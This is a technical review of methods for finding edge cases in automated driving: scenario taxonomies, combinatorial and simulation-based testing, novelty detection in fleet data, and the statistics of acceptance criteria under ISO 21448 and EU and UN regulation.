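The team compiled 210 scenario variables for ideas about the road itself. Many came from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, the US database of fatal crashes, and these were especially useful for unusual behaviour, such as swaying trailers and aggressive driving. For example, a system may follow the car ahead when lane markings disappear. The crash variables led the team to consider what happens if that car is swerving, and they proposed checking its path against landmarks.

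Crash records, however, describe what has been dangerous when people were driving, so they are unlikely to include a road sign that only a camera would mistake for a lorry.

The team built candidate scenarios by matching triggering events to variables, separating variables that could directly cause the problem from those that could make it harder to handle. For covered lane markings, they listed nine direct causes, including snow, sand and mud, and six complications, such as a bend or a narrow lane. Pairing each cause with each complication gives 54 candidates, such as slush on a left-hand bend. The team did not test any of the candidates in simulation or on the road.

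The total of 81 can be misleading because many entries describe a weakness rather than a condition on the road. For example, one entry is that the software may be slow to update its estimate of free space, which the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 would call a functional insufficiency. The total also depends on the level of detail, so a longer list may contain no additional ideas. Becker and colleagues show how one entry, on markings with too little contrast, could be split into separate entries for raised road studs, short markings in roadworks and a change of road surface.

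### Layers of the road and families of scenarios

Analysts also need a way to divide up the driving environment so that they don't forget part of it. One of the best known is the six-layer model, which began in PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway scenarios. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended it to towns and defined the layers more strictly. The last column of the table below gives an example for the lane change.

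| Layer | Contents | In a motorway lane change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, permanent signs | Three lanes with worn markings |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, guardrails, vegetation | A metal barrier that reflects radar |
| 3. Temporary modifications | Roadwork signs, covered markings | Temporary lines beside the old ones |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, people, animals | A motorcycle in the target lane |
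| 5. Environmental conditions | Light, rain, wind, wet or icy roads | Spray at night |
| 6. Digital information | Radio messages, the state of switchable signs | An overhead sign closing the target lane |

The boundaries between layers take some learning. A tree belongs to layer 4 while it is falling and to layer 3 once it lies across the road. A traffic light belongs to layer 1, but its current color belongs to layer 6. The model describes only what is there, not how people should behave, and it is independent of the vehicle. An analyst can use it as a reminder to consider spray, but not to show that spray will defeat a particular radar.

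ODD taxonomies divide the driving environment into attributes that a developer can include or exclude. Becker and colleagues grouped 210 variables by how long they last and how far they extend. They counted 31 lasting features of a whole region, such as the class of road, and 45 local ones, such as bends and bridges. Another 84 were temporary but normal, like rain, and 50 were departures from normal driving. The temporary variables make driving harder in the setting that the lasting features define.

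A description of the road still does not specify what the vehicle has to do there. In August 2026, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, proposed a list of 21 driving behaviours to fill this gap. All three work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries. Eight behaviours belong to motorways, eight to towns and five to freight hubs, where vehicles queue and dock. Crossing a behaviour b with a choice of conditions ω from the six layers gives what they call a scenario family:

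S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω.

The symbol ⊗ involves no calculation. It means only that the vehicle must perform b under the conditions ω.

The worked example is a lane change at night, in rain, on a road with three 3.6 m lanes and a friction coefficient of 0.6. Another vehicle cuts into the target lane, 1.5 seconds from a collision. To pass the test, the automated vehicle must keep a larger safety margin than in good weather (20% in this illustration) and settle in the new lane within 3 seconds of finishing the manoeuvre.

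An engineer could not yet run this scenario, although Shinde and colleagues call it concrete and executable. Its time to collision of 1.5 seconds could mean a 15 m gap closing at 10 m/s or a 30 m gap closing at 20 m/s, and most of the pass limits are symbols without values. The scheme's advantage is that it ties every scenario to a required behaviour and a measurable result.

Definitions of the layers vary between papers. Shinde and colleagues cite the Scholtes version but put traffic laws in layer 2, whereas Scholtes and colleagues use that layer for roadside structures and exclude norms from the model. Two companies could therefore both report full coverage of layer 2 after testing different things.

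The edge cases an analyst finds also depend on which behaviours are listed. None of the 21 specifically covers passing a closed lane or obeying an officer's hand signals, the subjects of Waymo's recalls in November 2026. An analyst could still find the closed-lane case by combining lane keeping with layer 3, but the list of behaviours doesn't mention lane closures. Shinde and colleagues describe their taxonomy as illustrative and incomplete.

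### A million combinations

Combining layers with behaviours multiplies the number of scenarios, as the parameters of the cut-in did. Even for a single manoeuvre, ten conditions with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations.

Testing every combination of ten conditions with four values each would take about a million tests. Combinatorial testing reduces this number by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. The ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. One test covers 45 of these, so covering them all takes at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests. This minimum is achievable for up to five four-value conditions, but for ten, good software needs about 30 tests.

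A smaller example shows how this works and what it can miss. Suppose the vehicle is moving into a lane behind another vehicle, and three conditions each have two possible values.

| Test | Road | Vehicle ahead | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Car | Day |
| 2 | Dry | Motorcycle | Night |
| 3 | Spray | Car | Night |
| 4 | Spray | Motorcycle | Day |

These four tests include every pair of conditions, such as spray with a motorcycle and a motorcycle at night, but none includes a motorcycle in spray at night. The system may fail only in that combination if spray weakens the radar, the motorcycle's thin profile weakens the radar echo further, and darkness weakens the camera.

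The gap grows as the conditions take more values. Any three of the ten conditions have 64 possible combinations of values, so 30 tests can cover at most 30 of them, and covering them all takes at least 64 tests. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that researchers have tried covering all combinations of three conditions for lane changes.

The argument for combining only two or three parameters at a time comes from software testing. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that one or two parameters caused most of the software failures studied, and that progressively fewer involved three or more. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019) warns that timing, how testers group values and more complex interactions can make this limit unreliable.

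Road hazards are harder to find than most software faults. The danger on Koopman, Kane and Black's icy road may depend on four conditions at once. Weather and distance also vary continuously, so a category such as "heavy rain" may contain both harmless and dangerous values. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a common remedy in which engineers first cover combinations of ranges, then draw exact values from each range, often according to how frequently they occur. Engineers may then group similar results and test only the centre of each group, which saves effort but risks discarding the extremes.

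*ComOpT* (2021) presents a tool that uses this method to cover combinations of road and traffic features while excluding impossible ones, such as a left turn on a straight road. In simulation, the tool found situations in which Apollo, Baidu's open driving software, hit crossing pedestrians or could not make a simple right turn. NIST also lists a study of driver assistance in which this kind of sampling greatly reduced the number of tests and remained effective at finding planted faults. However, planted faults may be easier to find than the limits of a sensor.

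### Checking the lists against the road

The main advantage of analysis is that it works before any data exist. Adding a rear-facing camera at the drawing stage costs little, but a finished fleet may have to be recalled to fit one. The work is also traceable, because a reviewer can follow the case of a swerving lead car from the condition to the hazard and the proposed remedy. This requires careful record-keeping, however. Four entries in the motorway study refer to a hazard H6, although the final list ends at H4.

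The obvious weakness of analysis is that it depends on what the analysts know and can imagine. Graubohm and colleagues report that Zhu and others criticise STPA for giving so little guidance on how to carry it out that it turns into random brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues reply that STPA directs analysts to specific causes of specific behaviours, so it does not rely only on one person's experience. That is true of most of the steps, but at the end someone still has to name the things in the world that could mislead a sensor. Graubohm and colleagues also concede that checking the thoroughness of an STPA remains an open problem.

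Some evidence suggests that the choice of method affects the results. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared people using STPA, fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts consider how each component could fail. Those using STPA scored 12% higher for effectiveness than those using FMEA and 21% higher than those using fault trees, but took 28 minutes longer on average than the fault-tree group. The experiment predates ISO 21448 and did not test whether analysts can predict triggering conditions on real roads.

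Analysing recorded data can identify conditions that experts leave out. Adee began with an expert model of why a lidar-based system fails to detect vehicles, which included weather, reflections and objects blocking the view. Statistical tests on recorded data then pointed to traffic density as another condition. Heavy traffic is common, so the experts probably overlooked its relevance rather than failing to imagine it.

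Comparing a predefined list with crash records gives a rough idea of how much the list can miss. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) matched a set of use cases to German crash records from 1999 to 2015. The use cases covered 77% of 4,231 crashes between one car and one cyclist, but only 44% of 1,574 between one car and one pedestrian. The project concentrated on cyclists, which may explain much of the difference. The use cases are also broad types of crash, so a crash can count as covered even if nobody anticipated the glare or parked van that caused it.

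An analysis can also list the right variable and still miss an edge case. Standing water, construction and traffic officers all appear among the variables in the 2020 motorway study, six years before Waymo's recalls over floods, closed lanes and hand signals. But the entry on covered lane markings includes water because it hides the lines. None of the study's four hazards is driving into deep water, which is reasonable for a study of steering within and between lanes. An analyst would have to start from a different hazard to derive a different scenario from the same variable.

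Waymo uses these methods. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) names fault trees, STPA and FMEA, and describes STPA as important for complex systems. The recalls show that Waymo's safety process as a whole did not prevent these events, but not whether its analysts missed the conditions or listed them and chose remedies that were too weak.

An analyst's list can also wrongly include conditions that the vehicle handles well. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes a way to check. Engineers run the same test with and without a suspected condition, such as reduced visibility, and compare the results. If performance drops, they vary the condition to find the point at which it begins to affect performance.

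## How are edge cases found in recorded driving and in simulation?

Recordings from a fleet contain situations that no analyst thought of, and a simulator can run more combinations of conditions than a fleet will encounter. Rahmani and colleagues therefore distinguish detecting edge cases in existing data from generating new ones. Detection can run on the vehicle, which then needs to store only the unusual moments. It can also run later on a company's servers, where slower and more thorough methods are practical.

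### Triggers in recorded driving

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so engineers write triggers that mark the few seconds worth a closer look.

| Trigger | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking or sharp steering | A child runs into the road | A vehicle drives smoothly between cones into a closed lane |
| Short distance to a collision | A motorcyclist runs a red light | Danger without another road user, such as a flood |
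| Disagreement between sensors | The lidar detects an object that the camera software does not report | An object that both miss |
| An unstable classification | The software labels a pedestrian as a vehicle, then as a bicycle | A wrong label that never changes |
| Novelty | An image looks unlike the training data | A familiar-looking scene with an unusual meaning, such as a road worker holding a stop sign |

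Engineers can flag possible edge cases by looking for disagreement between sensors. This compares one sensor's output with another's, so nobody has to label the images first. Engineers can also use later detections to find earlier misses. Software that misses a fallen ladder at 60 m will often recognise it at 15 m, and an engineer can then trace the ladder back through the recording to see how late the detection came.

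In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) used 90,000 scenes from the fleet of Nuro, a self-driving company. Each scene lasts 5 to 15 seconds and was cut from continuous recordings using triggers such as deceleration and distance to collision. A mostly automated tool labelled 10,000 of the scenes for 68 types of conflict taken from a US study of human drivers. The team used these labels to train a large vision-language model, which labelled the other 80,000 scenes. They then trained a much smaller network to reproduce the large model's labels from data the vehicle's perception software had already computed.

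The small network takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. On 2,000 test scenes it reached an average F1 score of 0.80, where 1 would mean no missed conflicts and no false ones. It did worst on conflicts with turning vehicles, missing 28% of them.

The large model got all 68 labels right in 76.2% of scenes, but only 84.5% of labels right overall. It must therefore have got about two thirds of the labels wrong in the remaining scenes, which looks more like a technical fault than ordinary labelling errors. The 68 types also leave out conflicts that involve only one vehicle, so this network would not label a drive into floodwater as a conflict.

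Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes Meteor, a tool that looks for the general weakness behind individual failures. In Mobileye's example, the driving software fails to detect some hazards on the road. Meteor generates the hypothesis that the software gives too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road surface. It then searches millions of hours of video for similar scenes. If the software fails on those too, the scenes become training data.

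Mobileye deliberately ignores combinations of conditions too rare to recur. This makes sense for training, which needs many examples, but such combinations may make up most of the heavy tail Koopman expects. Mobileye does not report how many weaknesses Meteor has found or how many of its hypotheses were wrong.

### How a novelty detector works

A novelty detector looks for scenes that differ from what the software has already processed, so it can work without anybody reacting to the danger, which braking triggers require. In *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) proposed an early version for a moving car's front camera. It gives a high score when a relevant object appears unpredictably in a relevant place. No single method suits both a dead pixel and a strange manoeuvre, so *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021)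 matches groups of detection methods to different levels of corner case.

Schmidt and colleagues, who define corner cases by their low probability in the training data, built a detector for changes that affect a whole image, such as bad weather. It works as follows:

1. An encoder, the part of a neural network that converts pixels into more abstract features, processes every training image.
2. The detector averages each feature over the whole image, which leaves one list of numbers per image, and stores the lists.
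3. It converts each new image into a list z in the same way.
4. It finds the 50th-nearest stored list, z₍₅₀₎, and calculates the score s = −‖z − z₍₅₀₎‖², so a more distant image gets a lower score.
5. It flags the image as a corner case if s falls below a chosen threshold.

Using the 50th neighbour instead of the nearest prevents a single odd training image from making a strange scene look familiar.

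The team trained the network on Cityscapes, a set of street images without bad weather, and tested the detector on images from elsewhere. The second column of the table shows how many familiar images the detector wrongly flagged when the threshold was set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The last two columns cover a simpler method, which averages a model's own uncertainty over the image. They show how often the models U3HS and Prior2Former (P2F) were each less certain about an unfamiliar image than about a familiar one, where random guessing would score 50%.

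| Unfamiliar images | Detector's false alarms | U3HS less certain | P2F less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | 0.85% | 10% | 70% |
| A2D2, another driving dataset | 0.85% | 37% | 19% |
| ACDC: fog, rain, snow and night | 0.20% | 30% | 45% |
| Rainy Cityscapes | 5.4% | 45% | 50% |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 62% | 50% | 66% |

The detector did very well except on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds artificial fog to ordinary Cityscapes images. The images from India, A2D2 and ACDC were taken with other cameras in other places, so the detector may have been reacting partly to those differences rather than to the weather.

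The detector's performance also depends on fog density. With a closely related version, false alarms fell from 84% in fog with a visibility of about 600 m to 7% at about 150 m. The detector mostly missed the lighter fog, which impaired perception less.

Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate will flag mostly ordinary scenes when unfamiliar ones are rare. Suppose 100 images in a million are unfamiliar. A detector that catches 95% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 0.85%, flags 95 unfamiliar images and about 8,500 ordinary ones, so only about one flagged image in 90 is unfamiliar. The detector is still useful for data mining, because engineers have to review fewer than 1% of the images, but it would be useless for telling a moving vehicle when to stop.

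### Why a confident model misses its blind spots

In seven of the ten comparisons above, a model's own uncertainty did worse than chance as a warning sign. U3HS's uncertainty was lower for the Indian street than for the familiar one in nine cases out of ten.

Much of this comes from training, which teaches a network to separate the categories in its data but does not penalize confidence about inputs that never occur there. An unfamiliar object can therefore produce features typical of "road" or "car", and the network labels it with full confidence. Schmidt and colleagues add that both models estimate uncertainty in a way suited to small unknown objects, and that averaging uncertainty over the image hides the pattern of uncertain pixels.

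Averaging causes the opposite problem in the distance-based detector, which can miss small objects because they hardly change the mean. When the team pasted white patches into images to imitate a sensor failure, the detector did not reliably find patches covering less than 0.7% of the image, and a distant pedestrian covers less than that.

The team therefore uses a separate method for unknown objects, which examines uncertainty pixel by pixel. They tested it on Lost & Found, a dataset of small obstacles on the road, with artificial fog added. At a 95% detection rate, even the lightest fog raised U3HS's false-alarm rate from 26% to 45%, while P2F's stayed between 15% and 18%. P2F's uncertainty therefore indicates unknown objects fairly well, although it is poor at identifying unusual scenes.

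### Searching for crashes in simulation

Engineers can use a simulator to create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) compares methods of searching for these situations by the simulator used, the system tested, the search objective, the scenario parameters varied and the algorithm for choosing the next run.

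The wet-motorway cut-in shows why the search objective should measure the margin, the distance left between the cars, and not only whether a run passes. The automated car closes on the other at 11.1 m/s and starts to brake after one second. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.6, an initial gap of 40 m leaves a margin of 18 m, and a gap of 30 m leaves 8 m. Both runs pass, but the algorithm can use the difference in margin to search towards a collision. It keeps the runs with the smallest margins, varies them slightly and tries again. With a gap of 25 m and a coefficient of 0.5, the margin is just over 1 m, and at 22 m the cars collide. This kind of search may need a few hundred runs instead of the million needed for a full grid.

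An unrestricted search soon finds crashes from which testers learn nothing about the automated car, such as another driver swerving into it at the last moment. *Dynasto* (2026) trains an adversarial driver by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. It rewards collisions that follow from plausible driving, taking into account how hard both cars can brake. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) searches directly over the paths of several road users and penalises traffic that departs too far from normal driving.

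Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to automated vehicles in 2018, looks for the most likely way to crash. At each step t, the algorithm chooses a disturbance aₜ, such as a pedestrian's next movement or an error in a sensor reading. Among all the sequences that end in a crash, it tries to find the one that maximises

Σ log p(aₜ | sₜ),

where p is the probability of the disturbance in the current situation sₜ. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose a pedestrian hesitates with a probability of 1 in 100 and then steps out with a probability of 1 in 50. That crash has a probability of 1 in 5,000. A crash that requires ten sensor errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10, has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, so the algorithm prefers the pedestrian.

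Engineers can then fix the most likely problem first. But the result doesn't measure the crash rate, because thousands of less likely sequences may together be more dangerous than the most likely one.

### Weighting rare crashes

Importance sampling can estimate a rate. Engineers make rare situations common in simulation, then reduce the weight of each resulting crash to compensate. If P(x) is the natural probability of a run x and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate is

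(1/n) Σ C(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where n is the number of runs and C is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a type of scenario occurs naturally in one run in a million, and engineers raise this to one in a hundred. Each crash in it then has a weight of 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻², or 10⁻⁴. If 100,000 runs produce 50 such crashes, the estimate is

50 × 10⁻⁴ / 100,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per run.

A direct calculation gives the same answer. About 1,000 of the runs contain the scenario, and 50 of those (5%) end in a crash. The scenario's natural probability is one in a million, so the probability of a crash is 5% of that, or 5 × 10⁻⁸. With natural sampling, engineers would need about a billion runs to see 50 crashes.

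This figure covers only one type of scenario. A single crash in any other run would have a weight of about 1 and would raise the estimate to 10⁻⁵, 200 times its current value. The estimate also depends on the natural frequency being right. If the scenario really occurs once in 100,000 runs, the true rate is ten times higher, and more simulation will not reveal the error. q must also be above zero wherever a crash is possible, because a situation that the test can never produce adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

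### Training traffic to test a car

Choosing q by hand is practical for one cut-in, but not for a long drive among many vehicles, each with 33 possible actions ten times a second. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose q. The surrounding vehicles behave like recorded human drivers almost all the time. At critical moments, the network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move. Training rewards the network for estimating the crash rate precisely rather than for causing as many crashes as possible.

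Ordinary reinforcement learning failed even when the network only had to cause crashes, a simpler version of the task, because nearly all the training data showed uneventful driving. The team therefore deleted the uncritical moments and joined the critical ones together, which is why the method is called "dense". This removed 80.5% of complete runs and 99.3% of all time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes. In one of these crashes, a vehicle cut in front of the automated car and forced it to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes into its path.

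The table compares how many tests each method needed for an estimate within about 30% of the crash rate, at 90% confidence.

| Setting | Normal simulated traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
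| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

Normal traffic requires so many tests because crashes are rare. At this precision, the number of tests is about (1.645 / 0.3)² / p, or 30 / p, where p is the crash rate per test. On the 400 m motorway, p was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷, which gives 190 million tests.

Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests of the 400 m drive in normal simulated traffic. The weighted results from their faster method matched these tests in total crash rate, crash type and crash severity, which is good evidence that the weighting works. But both sets of results come from simulation, so if the model of normal traffic misrepresents human drivers, the faster method reproduces the error.

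On the tracks, the team tested a real Lincoln car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The surrounding vehicles were virtual, so the car's sensors had no real vehicle to detect. The team varied only road geometry and moving objects, two of the six layers of the driving environment, and did not include rain, glare or roadworks.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach in an open-source simulator, adding pedestrians, cyclists, lane closures and weather. Each dangerous event has a condition that starts it, a behaviour and a probability. In one example, a driver who comes within 20 m of a vehicle at least 5 m/s slower may fail to brake. Sun and colleagues describe the method as uncovering unknown unsafe events. The timing and combination of events can surprise an engineer, but people choose which events to include.

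### Scenarios from language models and world models

Language models can propose scenarios that nobody has written down as parameters. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, October 2026) describes a framework that runs on a single laptop. One language model writes a scenario from a description of the system under test, its surroundings and its requirements. A second model critiques the draft, and the first revises it. A simulator then runs the scenario. If the system under test often fails, the framework prompts for similar scenarios. Otherwise, it prompts for something new.

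Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot in a circular room, not a car. The robot had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. The team ran 512 scenarios per method, 50 times each. The language models' scenarios caused more collisions and more unfinished tasks than random ones but covered less of the range of possible layouts. In one of the worst, a dense cluster of obstacles near the start led to 144 collisions in 50 runs. The team treats such clusters as a triggering condition as defined in ISO 21448.

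The comparison does not show that the language models were good at choosing layouts. Their layouts usually had the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit. Both random methods used 1 to 20 tiles, but one used 1 to 10 obstacles and the other used 5 to 10. A random method that always used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer baseline. Many of the test obstacles were also larger than those the robot had trained with. The team did not check whether any of the failures would happen to a physical robot, and they acknowledge the gap between simulation and reality.

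A world model is a neural network that learns from video how scenes look and change, and can generate new ones. Waymo (2026) introduced its own in February, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Waymo's examples of generated scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a person dressed as a T. rex. Engineers can change a scene with a written instruction, move other road users, or replay a recorded drive with the vehicle making a different decision. The model generates camera images and lidar data, and can convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo vehicle's sensors would record.

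Another simulated example is a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. In April, a Waymo vehicle in San Antonio detected floodwater and drove into it, according to the recall report published by NHTSA. Waymo has not published how its software behaved in the simulated flood, so outsiders cannot tell whether testing there would have revealed the mistake. Waymo's account also includes no figures on whether failures in generated scenes predict failures on the road.

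Mobileye bases its simulations on real failures, which is an advantage over inventing scenes. Once Meteor has confirmed a weakness, a second tool, Genario, recreates the failure and varies the light, weather, road layout and obstacles. But Mobileye does not report whether the variations that make its software fail in Genario also make it fail on the road.

### Does a simulated failure happen on the road?

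The main objection to all these methods is that a search in a simulator may find faults in the simulator rather than in the driving system. More effective search algorithms make this problem worse, because they will use anything that produces a crash, including an error in the tyre model or a reflection that no real camera would record.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between something simulated and its real counterpart. A simulator can also give different results when engineers repeat the same run, a separate problem that makes the gap harder to measure.

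Engineers can check a simulated failure by repeating it on a test track. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports such a check with Baidu's Apollo software. The researchers took two tests that had failed in simulation and ran them eight times in total with a real car. Five runs were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the pedestrian target after repeatedly inching forward while the target hesitated. No test that had been clearly safe in simulation was unsafe on the track, but one that had been marginally safe was.

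The simulator was thus useful for deciding where to look for failures, but it predicted distances poorly. In one track run, the car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. When the researchers repeated another test on the track, the minimum distance ranged from 3 m to 14 m. With so much variation, eight runs are too few to establish how often simulated failures also occur on the track.

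How much realism a simulator needs depends on what engineers are testing. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), practitioners from several companies said that a simulator may be good enough for testing planning software but not for testing perception. Reflections, shadows and material properties are hard to reproduce. Newer techniques, including world models, have reduced the differences between simulation and reality but not removed them.

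*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) supports this with hundreds of matched tests. The researchers compared real driving with pure simulation, a real vehicle linked to a simulated world, and mixed reality, which inserts virtual obstacles into real sensor data. Only mixed reality reproduced the failures from real driving. This suggests that real sensor data matter more than a real vehicle for reproducing failures, at least in the systems studied.

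A track test can expose a false failure, but it cannot reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out. If nobody has modelled plates of ice falling from the roof of a lorry, no search of the simulator will find that hazard. World models partly solve this problem because they learn from videos of many things that no engineer chose to include. But video does not contain lidar measurements, so Waymo has to teach its model to convert what it has learned from video into lidar data. Waymo presumably has few real lidar recordings of tornadoes or elephants to check the results against. Sun and colleagues also warn that vehicles in world models behave less realistically the longer a simulation runs.

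To use simulated results as statistical evidence, engineers need to measure how well those results agree with real ones. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give an example of formal reasoning about this agreement, but describe the example as only a first step.

Engineers can also use recorded driving to check their simulator. When a fleet encounters a new kind of failure, they can ask whether the simulator could have produced it. If the simulator cannot represent the cause, they have found a gap in both the simulator and the car. This check is possible only after a failure has occurred, and only if their triggers caught it.

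## How much testing would show that the remaining risk is acceptable?

No test can show that a vehicle will never cause harm. A developer therefore has to decide how much risk would be acceptable, then work out how much testing would show that the real risk is lower. ISO 21448 calls these the acceptance criterion and the validation target. ISO's examples are one accident per X km for the criterion and Y hours of driving without hazardous behaviour for the target, and the developer has to set X and Y.

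A criterion can also be a comparison instead of a rate. For example, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted steering correction by a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers can usually control.

### Choosing an acceptance criterion

ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable "in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers cannot calculate with that definition, so the standard lists several principles for deriving a criterion, including these four.

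| Principle | The remaining risk is acceptable if | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Reducing it further would cost far more than the benefit justifies | The cost and effect of further safety measures |
| Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM) | It adds very little to the risk of death that people face anyway | Death rates in the population |
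| Positive risk balance (PRB) | The system prevents more harm than it causes | Estimates of both kinds of harm |
| At least as good as existing systems (GAMAB, from the French) | A comparable system already in use is no safer | The safety record of that system |

The minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) principle comes from railway engineering. It starts from the age group with the lowest death rate, children and young teenagers, for whom the traditional reference value is 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. A single technology may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. For someone who spends 300 hours a year in robotaxis, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour.

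The same vehicle can meet one principle and fail another. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, 20 of them pedestrians, and robotaxis would kill 60, including 30 pedestrians. The robotaxis have a positive risk balance overall but are more dangerous to pedestrians than existing traffic. If a cheap extra sensor would save ten more lives, the robotaxis also fail ALARP, regardless of how they compare with human drivers.

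### Who sets the figure

In the European Union, manufacturers seeking approval for fully automated vehicles must define their own acceptance criteria under Regulation 2022/1426. They must take into account accident data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the art, where available. A footnote in the regulation gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. Manufacturers may use a different metric if they can show that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk.

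The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explains in its guidance that the figure comes from aggregate data on EU road accidents. It does not account for careful drivers or the state of the art, so a manufacturer that relies on it alone has considered only one of the three factors the regulation lists. The accident data also include crashes by drunk and exhausted drivers.

A limit per hour also allows slow vehicles more deaths per kilometre than fast ones. A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows one death per 500 million km at an average of 50 km/h, one per 250 million km for a shuttle averaging 25 km/h, and one per billion km for a motorway car averaging 100 km/h.

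The approval authority checks the manufacturer's argument through documents, audits, spot checks and tests. If it grants approval, the remaining risk counts as acceptable for the vehicle's entry into service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* left these provisions unchanged but added rules for automated valet parking. A car parking itself, at no more than 30 km/h, must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests. No finite number of tests can prove that a car avoids every collision, so someone still has to decide how many are enough.

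The UN adopted new rules on automated driving in June 2026. Manufacturers will have to use credible test methods, show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring performance on the road (UN News, 2026). A system must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Drafts of the rules relied more on safety management, a structured safety argument and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

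UN Regulation 185, one of the two new instruments, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The competent-driver benchmark is probably stricter than the average behind the EU figure, but it is harder to quantify because crash statistics do not record how often careful drivers crash.

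### From an accepted rate to a test distance

Annex C of ISO 21448 shows how to turn an accepted rate into a test distance. Betschinske and colleagues set out the reasoning as a hypothesis test. It assumes that hazardous events follow a Poisson distribution, which means that they occur independently, one at a time and at a constant average rate. If the accepted rate is A events per kilometre, a system exactly at the limit will produce λ = Aτ events on average in τ kilometres. The probability that it produces no more than k events is

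P(X ≤ k) = Σ e^(−λ) λ^i / i!, with i running from 0 to k.

Suppose the system passes only if no event occurs. A system at the limit then passes with probability e^(−Aτ), and a more dangerous one is less likely to pass. The developer chooses α, the highest tolerable probability of passing a system that is too dangerous, and sets e^(−Aτ) equal to it. This gives

τ = −ln(α) / A.

With α = 0.05 and an accepted rate of one event per million km, the test distance is 3.0 million km. If the test allows one event, solving e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05 gives λ = 4.74, so the distance rises to 4.7 million km.

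The longer test is worth considering because a good system can fail the shorter one through bad luck.

| True rate of events | Chance of no events in 3.0 million km | Chance of at most one event in 4.7 million km |
|---|---|---|
| One per million km (the limit) | 5% | 5% |
| One per 2 million km | 22% | 31% |
| One per 10 million km | 74% | 92% |
| One per 100 million km | 97% | 99.9% |

A system twice as safe as required will probably fail either test. A developer needs a system about ten times as safe as required to be reasonably sure of passing.

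The developer must choose between the tests before driving starts. Suppose a team plans for 3.0 million km without an event, sees one, and then extends the run to 4.7 million km, hoping to see no more. The extension gives a system at the limit a second chance to pass, raising its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

The example in ISO 21448 uses a confidence level of 67%, so a system at the limit has a one in three chance of passing. At that level, the required distance is only 1.1 million km. Betschinske and colleagues write that 99% confidence would take 4.6 times as much driving as 67%, although the formula gives about 4.2 times. They warn that lowering the confidence level to reduce the distance could look like negligence if there is no good reason for it.

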